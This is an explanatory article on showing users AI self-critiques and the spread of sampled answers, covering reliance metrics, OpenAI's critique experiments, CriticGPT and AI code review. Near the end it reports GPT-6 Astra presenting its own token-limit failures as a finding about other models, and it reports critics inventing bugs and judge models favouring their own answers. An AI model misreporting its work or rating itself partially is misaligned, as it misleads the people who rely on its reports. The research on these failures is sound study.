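# Showing users an AI's self-critiques and the disagreement among its sampled answers

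## What the two cues are and how their effect is measured

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the wording gives readers little help in deciding what to check. Researchers and AI companies have tried putting warnings beside the answers, and two kinds of warning come from the model itself. One is a self-critique, in which the model describes what may be wrong with its own answer. The other is a set of sampled answers, which a program collects by asking the same model the same question several times so the reader can see whether the answers agree.

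In an invented example, someone roasting a chicken asks how hot the middle of the meat should get, and the model replies "63 °C". US food-safety guidance for poultry is 74 °C (165 °F), but the cook can't tell from the answer alone that it is wrong. With a self-critique below the answer, the cook would also read that 63 °C is the usual figure for whole cuts of beef or pork and that poultry may need more. With sampled answers, the cook would see the 63 next to four other replies to the same question: 74, 74, 63 and 74. Three of the five replies are 74, the most common answer, so the sample agreement is 60%.

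Either display might lead the cook to check a reliable source, but either could also have appeared beside a correct answer. If the model had first answered 74 °C, a critique might still have contained the false objection that this temperature applies only to stuffed birds. That would be an invented flaw, meaning a fault listed in the critique that the answer does not have.

### Why one question gets several answers

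A language model builds its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows. Software turns the scores into probabilities and then draws one token at random, with the likelier ones favoured. A setting called temperature controls how strongly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature:

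P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens for the chicken, "74" with a score of 2 and "63" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives "74" a probability of 73%. A temperature of 0.5 raises that to 88%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "74" approaches 100%. Some systems also limit which tokens can be drawn, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single early draw can change the rest of the answer.

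Answers can still vary at a temperature of zero, although in theory they shouldn't. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All the responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". This happens because computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order changes with the number of requests the server is handling at once. Developers also cannot always adjust the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. To get several samples from such a model, a program sends the question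 again.

Ordinary users see a lot of this variation. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) tested 200 prompts that a chatbot would plausibly answer with a list. In July 2026, it sent each prompt 50 times from each of two countries to the public web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, collecting 60,000 answers. Two answers to the same prompt put a different item first 32% of the time. Stronger models still have this problem. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), Claude Fable 5 repeatedly sorted the same customer comments into themes, and on average more than half of the theme list changed between two runs.

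A few samples also give only a rough measure of disagreement. If "74" has a 73% chance on each draw, all five draws will be "74" about one time in five, and the cook will see no disagreement even though each draw had a 27% chance of giving another answer. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found a similar problem. When the two most frequent first items were within ten percentage points of each other, eight runs identified the one that was truly more frequent only about half the time, and 25 runs did so about 60% of the time.

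### Where a self-critique comes from

A simple way to get a self-critique is to give the model the question and its finished answer in a second prompt and ask what might be wrong. The model writes the critique as it writes any other text, choosing each token partly at random, so repeating the request may produce a different critique. If the model learned something false about poultry in training, that error can affect both the answer and the critique. The wording of the request also matters. "List the errors in this answer" presupposes that there are errors, so a model that follows instructions will tend to list some.

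The more expensive way is to train a critique model, which points out flaws in its own outputs or another's. Developers gather outputs in which people have found or planted flaws. They collect critiques of these outputs, which people write or grade, and train the model to produce more critiques like those that scored well. If developers reward the model for every real flaw it finds, it misses few flaws but invents many. Penalising invented flaws makes it report fewer flaws overall, so it also misses some real ones.

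### What a warning has to do

A cue can help people only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones and people respond to that difference. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) quote a definition of good reliance with the same two parts, which are that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and that they act on that judgment.

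Neither cue is automatically informative. If a critique model finds fault with every answer, readers can't use its critiques to tell good answers from bad ones, however well written they are. Sampled answers can agree because the model repeats the same mistake every time, and they can disagree without any error because a question has several good answers. For example, "Queens" and "New York City" are both correct answers to where Feynman was born. (Semantic entropy, a measure of how widely samples spread over different meanings, is meant to ignore differences of wording.) Consistency across runs also proves little. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that when a prompt asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first in every run, while Perplexity named the same three other sports every time and never Kambala. Someone who reran the prompt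 on only one of these services would not have seen that another disagreed.

A cue that flags wrong answers more often than right ones can still mislead users when most answers are right. In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 10% wrong. A critique that flags 80% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones would flag 80 wrong answers and 270 right ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
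|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right answers | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

Of the 350 flagged answers, 80 (about 23%) are wrong, so most flags are false alarms. The flag is still informative, because a flagged answer is about seven times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one.

A user who rejects every flagged answer avoids 80 errors but also discards 270 correct answers. The model is right on 77% of the flagged questions, so this helps only if the user's own answers to them are right more often than that. A user who would get 60% of them right ends up with 840 correct answers out of 1,000, fewer than the 900 for someone who never read the critiques. Looking up each flagged answer in a reliable source would raise the total to 980, but it would take 350 look-ups, more than four for every error found.

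A user who trusts every unflagged answer accepts 20 wrong ones among 650, an error rate of about 3%. That is better than 10% for someone who never checked anything, but a careful reader may do worse than before. If a reader used to check all 1,000 answers and catch half of the errors, 50 slipped past. If the same reader now checks only the flagged answers and still catches half of the errors there, 40 are caught and 60 are missed, including the 20 in unflagged answers. The critique helps this reader only if it raises the catch rate on flagged answers above 62.5%, perhaps by pointing to the exact fault.

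The 23% depends on the model's error rate as much as on the critique. With the same critique, 73% of flags would be justified if half of the answers were wrong, but only about 5% if 2% were wrong. A critique that seems accurate when tested on many wrong answers can therefore raise mostly false alarms when used with a model that is rarely wrong.

The same problem arises in medical screening. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the textbook case of a mammogram that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive once have it. Physicians often get this wrong, and some give the 80% detection rate as the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. There is little reason to expect chatbot users to do better without help.

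### Counting what people do

Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, underreliance means rejecting it when it is right, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both. All three describe actions that an experimenter can count.

The most obvious measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's. It runs high because people often already had the same answer in mind. Most experimenters therefore have participants answer alone, see the AI's answer with or without a cue, and then answer again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure of this kind. It lets the experimenter compute the switch fraction, the share of cases in which a person who first disagreed with the AI changes to its answer. The two fractions can differ widely. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked people to predict, with advice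 from a single AI, whether a defendant would reoffend. The final answers matched the AI's in 80% of cases, but people who had first disagreed with it switched in only 33% of cases.

The switch fraction doesn't distinguish switches that correct a mistake from switches that introduce one. This matters because explanations can make people rely on an AI more without improving their decisions, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two separate measures for cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when the person was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often the person keeps their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. A person who always chose the right answer in these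 cases would score 100% on both.

In the following invented example, people answer 100 yes-or-no questions under each of three displays. Under each display, the person's initial answer and the AI's answer are both right on 50 questions and both wrong on 15. Only the person is wrong on 20, and only the AI is wrong on 15. People keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

| | Plain answer | Cue that people use case by case | Cue that makes people wary of everything |
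|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to a correct AI answer (of 20) | 12 | 16 | 6 |
| Keeps a correct answer against a wrong AI (of 15) | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Switch fraction (of 35) | 60% | 60% | 29% |
| RAIR | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| RSR | 40% | 67% | 73% |
| Correct final answers (of 100) | 68 | 76 | 67 |

With the plain answer, RAIR is 12 out of 20 and RSR is 6 out of 15. People switch to a correct answer 12 times and to a wrong one 9 times, for a total of 21 switches in 35 disagreements. The cue in the middle column leaves the switch fraction unchanged, but people do much better because more of their switches are to correct answers. They get 76 answers right, compared with 65 on their own and 70 for the AI. In the last column, people mostly stop following the AI. This raises RSR from 40% to 73%, which on its own would look like a success in reducing overreliance, but they get one fewer answer right than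 with no cue.

Published rates of overreliance need careful reading because researchers count it in two main ways. Under the plain display, people end up with the AI's wrong answer in 24 of the 30 cases where it errs, or 80%. In 15 of those 24, the person had already made the same mistake on their own. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases, arguing that nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or merely agreed with it. By their method, the rate is 9 of the remaining 15, or 60%. Of the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten use the first method, ten use the second, and two use a third.

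Measuring RSR also requires many AI errors, and a good model makes few. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the AI adviser was 86% accurate at telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, so they selected reviews to make half of its advice wrong. This is a sensible way to test whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice, but a poor guide to how well a warning would work in daily use, because a flag is right far more often when half of the answers are wrong than when a tenth are.

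These measures are even harder to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that the counts depend on the user making a single decision about an answer that is either right or wrong. In a real conversation, the user may have no answer in mind beforehand, accept part of a reply and ignore the rest, or ask for something with no correct answer.

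Asking people how far they trust the AI can miss a cue's effect on their behavior, though it is much easier than measuring that behavior and many experimenters do it. Trust is an attitude, and people often act against their attitudes. They may take advice from a banker they don't trust, for example, because they have nothing better to go on. A trust rating also covers the system as a whole, whereas a useful cue changes what people do from one answer to the next. In the hotel-review experiment, Schemmer and colleagues showed one group the AI's verdict alone and another group the verdict with the influential words highlighted. RAIR was 30% in the first group and 39% in the second, a borderline result statistically, while average trust was nearly the same, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale.

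What users say about an AI can even suggest the opposite of how they behave. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI shallow and weak at mathematics but still relied on it heavily. Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants whether they had felt pressure from the AI and whether it had seemed more intelligent than they were, then compared these ratings with how often each person switched. Only 3 of the 18 correlations were statistically significant. With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed modest correlations, but ratings so loosely related to behaviour are not a substitute for measuring it.

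## AI critiques of summaries

Much of the research on AI critiques builds on an experiment that OpenAI published in June 2022. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write summaries and criticise them, then tested whether its critiques helped people find flaws. They were concerned about a weakness in how companies train models, which is partly by having people rate the models' answers. If the raters keep missing some kind of error, a model can learn to write answers that look good but are wrong. Critiques might help raters notice those errors.

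Each summary covered one aspect of a text. In one example, the request is to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game, since the king is Steve from Minecraft. Most of the model's critiques, like this one, pointed out something missing. Such omissions are hard to notice without studying the text.

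### How the model learned to criticise

OpenAI's contractors wrote more than 6,000 requests and summaries for over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. The researchers trained a model on these and then had the contractors criticise the summaries it wrote. They used about 15,000 of those critiques for training. Finally, the contractors read critiques by the model and marked as helpful those that pointed out a real shortcoming.

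The model learned by imitation. Its training did not reward it for finding flaws or penalize it for inventing them, so nothing encouraged it to find flaws that the contractors would have missed.

The same model also learned to say whether a summary had any flaw at all. For this yes-or-no question, the researchers used the probabilities that the model gave to the two words:

flaw score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

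If "Yes" has a probability of 60% and "No" has 20%, the flaw score is 0.75. The score was separate from the critique. The prompt for a critique always stated that the summary had a flaw, so the model objected to every summary, including perfect ones. One answer about Bach's motets listed three ways to accompany the singers and got a flaw score of only 0.18. The model still objected that the answer "could be phrased as a complete sentence" and raised two other objections. The human evaluator rejected all three objections.

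In the first five of ten random samples printed with the paper, people accepted 15 of 30 raw critiques as helpful. Their verdicts were not always consistent. For one story, they accepted the remark that the answer "could mention the Transitioners" but rejected the remark that it "should mention the Transitioners".

### Finding flaws with and without critiques

For the main experiment, Saunders and colleagues chose longer texts, of roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens, and collected three summaries for each request. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote an honest one and then a misleading one with a serious flaw that was hard to spot. Six other contractors then looked for flaws, two for each summary, one with critiques and one without. The researchers told them to list as many flaws as they could and to read only as much of the text as they needed.

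The assisted evaluators saw up to eight critiques, which the model wrote at temperatures from 0 to 1. A program removed duplicates and put the critiques with the highest predicted helpfulness at the top. Evaluators could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which evaluators found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
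| Misleading summaries in which evaluators found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws reported per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that evaluators who saw AI critiques found about 50% more flaws in the model's own summaries. They also found more flaws in the honest human summaries, although Saunders and colleagues give no separate percentage for these. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but the evaluators also found more major and critical ones. They took slightly longer than unassisted evaluators, mainly because they had more to write down.

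The misleading summaries are the best evidence because their writers recorded the planted flaw in advance. Without such a record, an evaluator who adopts a bad critique looks the same as one who finds a real flaw. The increase from 27% to 45% is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

The same writers also judged whether the other reported flaws were valid. The share that were valid hardly changed, which suggests that evaluators didn't just accept whatever the model proposed. But evaluators reported more flaws overall, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

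It is less clear whether critiques help people decide what to do with an answer. The evaluators' job was to find flaws, whereas most people who see a critique beside a chatbot's answer just want to use the answer. None of the evaluators had to accept or reject a summary, so the experiment can't measure overreliance or underreliance. The drop in ratings from 5.6 to 4.9 might reflect justified doubt or general wariness.

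Saunders and colleagues had first tried a task closer to a decision, in which evaluators chose the better of two answers. They took the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the correct choice. Human-written critiques made individual evaluators more accurate, but the model's critiques produced only small gains that could have been chance. They dropped this task because detecting an effect required too much human labour.

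### Detecting a flaw and stating it

A model might detect that a summary is flawed without being able to say what is wrong with it. To find out, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: producing an answer, telling whether it is flawed, and stating the flaw. They put all three on the same scale by using each ability to choose between two summaries:

1. The model writes two summaries for the same request. One of them, taken at random, is the baseline and represents the ability to produce an answer.
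2. To measure detection, the researchers keep the summary with the lower flaw score.
3. To measure stating, the model writes a critique of each summary. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers keep the summary with the less serious flaw. An invalid critique counts as the least serious.
4. Evaluators compare each kept summary with the baseline. The more often it wins, the better the ability that selected it.

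Even a perfect choice would win only 75% of the time, because the baseline is already the better summary in half of the cases and the resulting tie counts as half a win. The gap between detecting and stating is the difference between their win rates.

In an invented example, the model writes two summaries of an article about a factory closure, and one gives the wrong number of lost jobs. The wrong summary has a flaw score of 0.7 and the right one 0.4, so detection keeps the right one. But the model's only critique of the wrong summary is that it could mention when the factory opened. Its critique of the right summary, that it omits the company's statement, is more serious. A person checks both critiques and finds them valid, so stating keeps the wrong summary.

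On the real summaries, the models were better at detecting flaws than at stating them, and the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. They were also better at detecting flaws on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the critique must name a condition that the answer fails to meet. They were better at stating flaws on six-digit addition and on a reading-comprehension test. The method may partly explain this, because it gives critiques an advantage. Every critique gets an outside check, by a person for summaries and by a program for the puzzles, but the flaw score does not.

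When people judged eight critiques of each summary, their choices improved but still seemed to fall short of the model's flaw score. In a separate test of telling an honest summary from a misleading one, the flaw score was more accurate than the model's rating of its own best critique, however many critiques it wrote.

OpenAI concluded that models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". Saunders and colleagues also raise another possible explanation, that the flaw score depends on clues that aren't flaws, such as the writing style of a contractor whose summaries often drew criticism. Such a score can still be a useful warning, but the model would have no specific objection to state. The win rates can't distinguish between the two explanations.

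Users shouldn't take a missing critique to mean that the model found no flaws. The OpenAI model always wrote a critique, but a product that displayed only critiques with high predicted helpfulness would often show none. In the factory example, such a product might show nothing beside the wrong summary, even though the model had given that summary a flaw score of 0.7. Showing the score as well would warn users but wouldn't tell them where the flaw was.

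Even people who were looking for flaws, with up to eight critiques to help them, missed 55% of the planted ones. Suppose the flag in the earlier example of 1,000 answers caught only 45% of the wrong answers instead of 80%, and still flagged 30% of the right ones. About 8% of the unflagged answers would then be wrong, compared with 10% of all answers, so the absence of a flag would give users almost no reassurance.

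### Larger models and harder flaws

Saunders and colleagues also compared five models of increasing capability. People rated the larger models' self-critiques as helpful more often, although even the best model's critiques were helpful much less often than human ones. Larger models, unlike small ones, could also use their critiques to improve their own summaries. But asking a large model to improve a summary without a critique worked about as well for the same amount of computing.

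Larger models' summaries were also harder to criticise. Evaluators could find no flaws in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries, compared with more than 30% of the best models'. Even when people had found a flaw in a summary, a given critique model was less likely to write a helpful critique if the summary came from a larger model. Larger models were still better at criticising their own summaries, because their critiques improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticise.

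This result may not hold in general. The trend was less clear on the puzzles, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it was fundamental. The measurement also depends on what people notice. Unassisted evaluators found flaws in 54% of the model's summaries and assisted evaluators in 78%, so many summaries that seem flawless to one reader have flaws. If larger models make subtler mistakes, people will miss more of them, and the models' output will look better than it is.

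### Tests with known flaws

Researchers can get around this problem by using answers whose errors experts have already marked. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five such datasets, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the artificial language Lojban. Models made some of the errors without being asked to. For the main medical set, the researchers picked exam questions so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong, and had clinicians explain what was wrong with its reasoning. Other errors were deliberate, like the bugs that OpenAI's contractors planted in code to train its later critique model, CriticGPT. For the science set, GPT-4 drafted deceptive explanations, and specialists, most with doctorates, rewrote many of them to make the errors subtler.

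Even experts found it hard to say what counted as an error. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question in the main medical set, and for 97 of the 319 questions neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. Two doctors checked 2,383 sentences in model-written arguments about surgery for problems and disagreed about 479 of them.

Recchia and colleagues tested whether models could tell that a solution was flawed and whether they could identify the specific error. Scores varied widely among the five models, all from late 2024 or early 2025, and human experts beat the best of them on some tasks. Current models are much stronger, but the two abilities are still worth testing separately because a correct verdict can come with a bad explanation. In the programming set, experts found problems in 323 of 648 explanations that gave the right verdict on whether the code worked.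 GPT-4 wrote many of these after a prompt had suggested the verdict, so ordinary critiques may be better. Still, someone who gets a justified warning with the wrong reason may check that reason, find no error there and accept a bad answer.

### Models judging their own work

A self-critique can repeat the false belief behind the answer, as in the chicken example. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that rereading can't supply a missing fact. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) tested models that use outside software and found that they had more trouble noticing a wrong choice of tool when the tool ran normally than noticing a mistake that produced an error message. The weaker models also flagged correct steps as errors.

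Recent tests have produced different results on how much worse models are at checking their own work than other models' work. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models find errors in step-by-step reasoning about sound recordings. Four models did worse on their own reasoning than on other models' reasoning, with the largest gaps for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1. Two others, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B, did better on their own. Some of the best critics overall were substantially worse at finding their own errors.

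A different model can help by noticing different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may come more from GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer than from using two different models. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude. This was a small experiment by one researcher, and planted errors may not resemble the ones Claude makes.

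Models may also rate their own work too highly. Researchers usually study this by having a model judge several answers, including one of its own. A judge may pick its own answer without being biased, either because that answer is better or by chance when it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known experiments and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty.

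The remaining bias varies by model and by how it is measured. When answers were of equal quality, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own answers, 9 marked them down and 3 did neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down the most. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank the same medical answers, and all eight favoured their own, including the two whose answers ranked lowest overall. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared models' judgments with people's and also found self-preference in most cases.

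One possible cause is that models prefer text that seems familiar. When *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared texts that were about equally predictable to the judge, the bias remained clear on programming tasks but almost vanished on medical ones. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models strongly prefer AI-written text but have no detectable extra preference for their own.

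Current models still produce work that needs checking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on everyday tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A self-critique might easily repeat this misunderstanding and recommend more runs or better charts without mentioning the token limit.

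Models can also find serious problems in their own work but do little about them. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI agents reviewed their own research and identified many of the issues that expert reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings, and they kept pursuing unpromising ideas. Someone who read those reviews in time could have changed the plan.

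## AI critiques of computer code

A bug in a program is usually easier to confirm than a flaw in a summary, because someone can run the code or trace what it does. This is one reason OpenAI chose code for its next large experiment on critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews code written by ChatGPT, quoting a passage and commenting on what is wrong with it.

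In one example, a user asks for a Python function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's full path begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly pointed out that someone could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name. For example, "/safedir_old" would pass. But CriticGPT also warned of possible vulnerabilities because the function opens files only for reading, which is hardly a fault, since the user hadn't asked for a function that writes files. A user who read both comments would have to work out which one mattered.

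### Planting bugs to train a critic

OpenAI's earlier model for summaries learned by imitating critiques that people had written. CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of critiques, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This works only if the raters can tell a good critique from a bad one. With an ordinary ChatGPT answer, they may overlook the same bug as the critique, or be unable to disprove an obscure claim. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors plant bugs:

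1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug. In one case, a function was supposed to create several separate lists. After the edit it returned the same list several times, so changing one would change them all.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had just caught it while reviewing the code.
3. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code three times. If it finds the bug every time, they are supposed to plant a harder one.
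4. The contractor compares four critiques, three by models and one made from their own description. They score each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentions the planted bug, misses other severe problems, contains a trivial complaint or invents a bug. They also give an overall score.
5. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the overall rankings. CriticGPT then writes many critiques, and training makes the ones with high predicted scores more likely.

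Raters agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they could check them against a description of a planted bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

### Inserted bugs and natural bugs

The researchers tested CriticGPT on planted bugs held out of training and on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. The second set came from answers that a contractor had already marked down for a clear fault. These bugs are more realistic but also easier to find, since a person had caught each one before.

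For comparison, contractors from the same pool wrote their own critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per critique. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs, and raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to a person's only 62.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs and had learned to ignore some kinds of error that were rare among them.

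McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mainly to shorter reviews, but also to the difficulty of some bugs and gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular software libraries. The researchers think some people could surely outperform the models.

They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. The other roughly three-quarters of the warnings did not lead the reviewer to confirm a serious problem. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. CriticGPT may have picked out worse answers, helped reviewers see faults in them, or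 swayed reviewers toward lower ratings, and the comparison can't separate these effects.

CriticGPT could sometimes describe a bug that a separate detector missed. The researchers trained detectors to judge only whether someone had tampered with the code. In the tenth of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so a low suspicion score would have been a poor reason to withhold a critique. By contrast, OpenAI's earlier models had been better at detecting flaws in summaries than at describing them.

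### More bugs found, more bugs invented

A critique with more comments is more likely to identify a real bug, but also more likely to include a mistake. McAleese and colleagues found that the models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Reinforcement learning had made CriticGPT cautious. Its comments were more often correct, but on naturally occurring bugs its critiques could miss more of the severe problems than ChatGPT's did.

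To control this without retraining the model, the researchers added a search that they call Force Sampling Beam Search. A program forces the model to highlight passages of the code and comment on them, and samples 28 critiques for each answer. It then picks the critique with the highest total:

total = reward-model score + length bonus × number of highlighted passages

Suppose one critique highlights two passages and has a reward-model score of 1.0, while another highlights five and scores 0.4. With a length bonus of 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. (These numbers are invented.)

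The researchers tried four bonuses, corresponding to the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of critique length among the samples. With larger bonuses, critiques covered more of the severe problems but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. For their main results they used the 50th percentile, which gave four highlighted passages on average. They don't know which setting is best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would require repeating the whole training process at each one.

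For a person reading the comments, the best setting depends on what a false alarm costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI code reviewer and give a formula for the value of showing a comment:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In an invented example, an AI's comment points out a possible bug that would waste 60 minutes of a developer's time if it went unnoticed. Checking the comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is worth showing if it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. A comment about a typo that would waste only 2 minutes isn't worth showing even if it is certain to be correct.

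OpenAI let this reviewer miss somewhat more bugs so that more of its comments would be worth reading. OpenAI accepts more false alarms to catch more bugs in the automated checks it uses to train code-writing models, because false alarms there don't waste a developer's time.

### Does a person with a critic do best?

McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a draft, which they could edit, cut or extend. Contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. Other contractors then rated the resulting critiques.

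| | Person alone | CriticGPT alone | Person with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques covering all clear and severe problems | Fewest | More | About as many as CriticGPT alone |
| Critiques containing an invented bug | Fewest | Most | In between |
| Preferred to a critique by a person alone (natural bugs) | – | 62.8% | 60.4% |

The case for teaming people with CriticGPT rests on the first two rows together. When CriticGPT works alone, a smaller length bonus makes it invent fewer bugs but also miss more real ones. On natural bugs, the team's critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's did at any setting with similar coverage. By deleting comments, people removed more of the bad ones than the search could for the same loss of coverage.

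*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, is less favourable about CriticGPT, saying that it did better than individual people but "could not help the human-AI team exceed the AI's own performance". This is right about the number of bugs caught, since McAleese and colleagues themselves report that teams caught about as many as the critics did alone.

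The preference figures also support Jain and colleagues. Raters were told to favour critiques that were both accurate and comprehensive, so inventing fewer bugs should have helped the human-AI team. Yet raters preferred the team's critiques over an unassisted person's slightly less often than they did CriticGPT's. The 2.4-percentage-point gap is well within chance, but it gives no sign that raters found the team's critiques better overall.

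The team's advantage also depends on a less reliable measurement. Raters agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about its other qualities, and they may not notice when a plausible bug is invented. The team is the better choice where false alarms are harmful, such as when a wrong critique leads to a wrong training label. For finding as many bugs as possible, the experiment gives little reason to pay a person to edit the critic's list.

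The researchers ran a separate experiment on whether critiques help people make the right decision about code, which these comparisons don't measure. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one that passed the contest's tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to choose the correct one and could not run the code. The critiques made no significant difference.

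This test used an early critic without the search method. The critic got only one attempt at each critique, although the problems were so hard that ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve them. A newer critic might do better, but OpenAI's summary experiments had also shown clearer benefits for listing flaws than for choosing between answers. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) also acknowledges that contractors sometimes label answers wrongly after reading critiques that describe nonexistent bugs.

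### Review comments in daily use

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code in isolation. Professional developers more often see AI critiques in a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it becomes part of a shared program. The author of the change can act on a comment, dispute it or ignore it.

Early AI review tools had little effect on code. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied popular AI reviewers on the code-sharing site GitHub. For the four tools with enough data, they used language models to judge whether later code changes addressed each comment. Depending on the tool, the changes addressed between 0.9% and 19.2% of AI comments, compared with 60% of human comments in the same projects. Tools that commented on a particular block of changed lines did better than those that reviewed a whole file at once. About 40%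 of the most widely used tool's comments contained no specific suggestion, which gave the code's author little to act on.

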